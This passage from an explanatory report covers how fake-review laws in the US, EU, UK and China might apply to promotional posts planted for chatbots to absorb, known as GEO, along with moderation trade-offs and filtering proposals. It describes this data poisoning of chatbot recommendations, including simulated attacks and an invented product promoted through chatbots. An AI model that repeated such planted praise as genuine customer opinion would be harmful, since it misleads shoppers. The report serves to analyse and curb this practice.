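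| European Union | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, with bans on fake reviews since May 2022 | Traders and those acting for them | At least 4% of turnover in the countries affected, for coordinated cross-border cases |
| United Kingdom | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, with bans on fake reviews since April 2025 | Traders who post, commission or facilitate them, and some publishers | 10% of worldwide turnover |
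| China | Advertising Law | Publishers of advertisements that people can't identify as such | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) |
| China | Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Businesses that promote falsely or organise fake reviews for others | 2 million yuan (about $280,000) |

Under the American rule, a brand that buys fake reviews is liable if it should have known they were fake, even if it didn't actually know. Ostrelle's maker therefore couldn't necessarily avoid liability by saying it had bought "distribution" and asked no questions. If every post counted as a violation, 300 posts could in theory cost it about $16 million.

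The rule less clearly covers a post written for a machine. It defines a consumer review as one published on a site that is at least partly dedicated to reviews, which may exclude an ordinary forum. A forum post could instead be a testimonial, which the rule defines as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects a real customer's experience. The agency that placed the posts could argue that hardly any consumers saw them. The FTC could answer that anyone can read them, and that their whole purpose was to reach shoppers with the claim through a chatbot. The FTC's argument seems stronger, but a court would have to accept it.

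The European and British bans avoid some of this difficulty. Both prohibit posing as a consumer and commissioning fake reviews in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that a particular post misled anyone. They also prohibit paid editorial content that hides the payment, which could cover a placement by a real journalist or blogger.

British law might even apply to chatbot operators. It requires businesses that publish reviews, or information derived from them, to take reasonable steps against fake reviews. A chatbot answer that says "customers love Ostrelle" arguably contains information derived from reviews. The regulator and the courts would have to decide whether the operator counts as a publisher and what steps would be reasonable.

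In China, an unlabelled promotional article can break the Advertising Law whether a person or a language model reads it. But the maximum fine for hiding an advertisement is small compared with the trade's prices. It equals the price of six months of the service that Caixin Global found on sale to listed companies. The heavier penalties for false promotion suit the invented wristband better than an article whose claims are all true. Li Fumin, a researcher quoted by Cheng, called the practice false advertising and unfair competition, and said it violates consumers' rights.

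Cheng also reported in March 2026 that China had no specific regulations on GEO services, though the market regulator planned to do more about digital advertising, including AI-generated content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has since listed malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning. Vendors can tell from this that the government disapproves, but not when ordinary optimisation becomes malicious.

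Enforcement against fake reviews doesn't always lead to a fine, and none of the cases described here depended on chatbot output. In 2019, the FTC settled with the skincare brand Sunday Riley, whose staff had posted fake reviews on Sephora's website for almost two years. The company promised not to do it again and paid nothing. The new rule allows fines in such cases, and in December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. In Britain, Google and Amazon promised the competition regulator in 2025 that they would do more against fake reviews, and neither paid a fine.

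Regulators can demand contracts, invoices and messages to find out who paid for a campaign, whereas moderators and researchers can usually show at most that accounts are coordinated. Identifying the payer also protects a brand whose rival planted clumsy praise to get it into trouble. But this works best when the client and agency are within the regulator's jurisdiction, and these laws cover trade, so they wouldn't apply to a network like Pravda that promotes a government's version of a war instead of a product.

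### Who pays for mistakes

Platforms can harm real customers by mistaking them for a campaign. On a forum where few accounts are coordinated, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more genuine accounts than fake ones. Users also accuse one another. According to Tech Brew, commenters in busy Reddit threads now accuse each other of using ChatGPT, although Reddit has no general ban on AI-written posts. A customer who used a chatbot to correct the grammar of an honest review could easily face such an accusation.

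Volunteers also do much of the moderation. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote around 5% of the text on Reddit and Wikipedia, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn. Gilbert, who moderates the forum AskHistorians and studies online communities, partly credits moderators for the lower share and describes their work as "grueling". The sites differ in many other ways, and AI-written text isn't necessarily promotional, so the comparison doesn't measure how much planted promotion moderators remove. But if a site relies on volunteers to read suspicious posts, their workload grows as those posts become easier to write.

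Moderators can save themselves work by restricting a whole subject, as r/biohackers did when it confined peptides to weekly threads. This makes promotion easier to monitor, but both people and chatbots may have more trouble finding an answer about side effects in a long thread than on its own page. If honest users stop posting while the sellers move to another forum, planted posts could make up a larger share of all posts about peptides.

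The strictest proposals would mostly benefit well-known companies. Song Xiangqing, vice-president of the Commerce Economy Association of China, suggested to Cheng a "white list" of trusted sources. This would have kept out the articles about the invented wristband. It could also keep out independent reviews of a good new product until a listed publication covered it, and large brands get such coverage far more easily than small ones. In the simulated attacks, a filter that allowed only brands the model already recognized removed most of the legitimate recommendations along with the fake one.

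Reddit's verified brand profiles are less restrictive. A small company can use one to answer a question about eczema under its own name, and readers can take its commercial interest into account. Chatbot users benefit only if the chatbot says that the praise came from the company.
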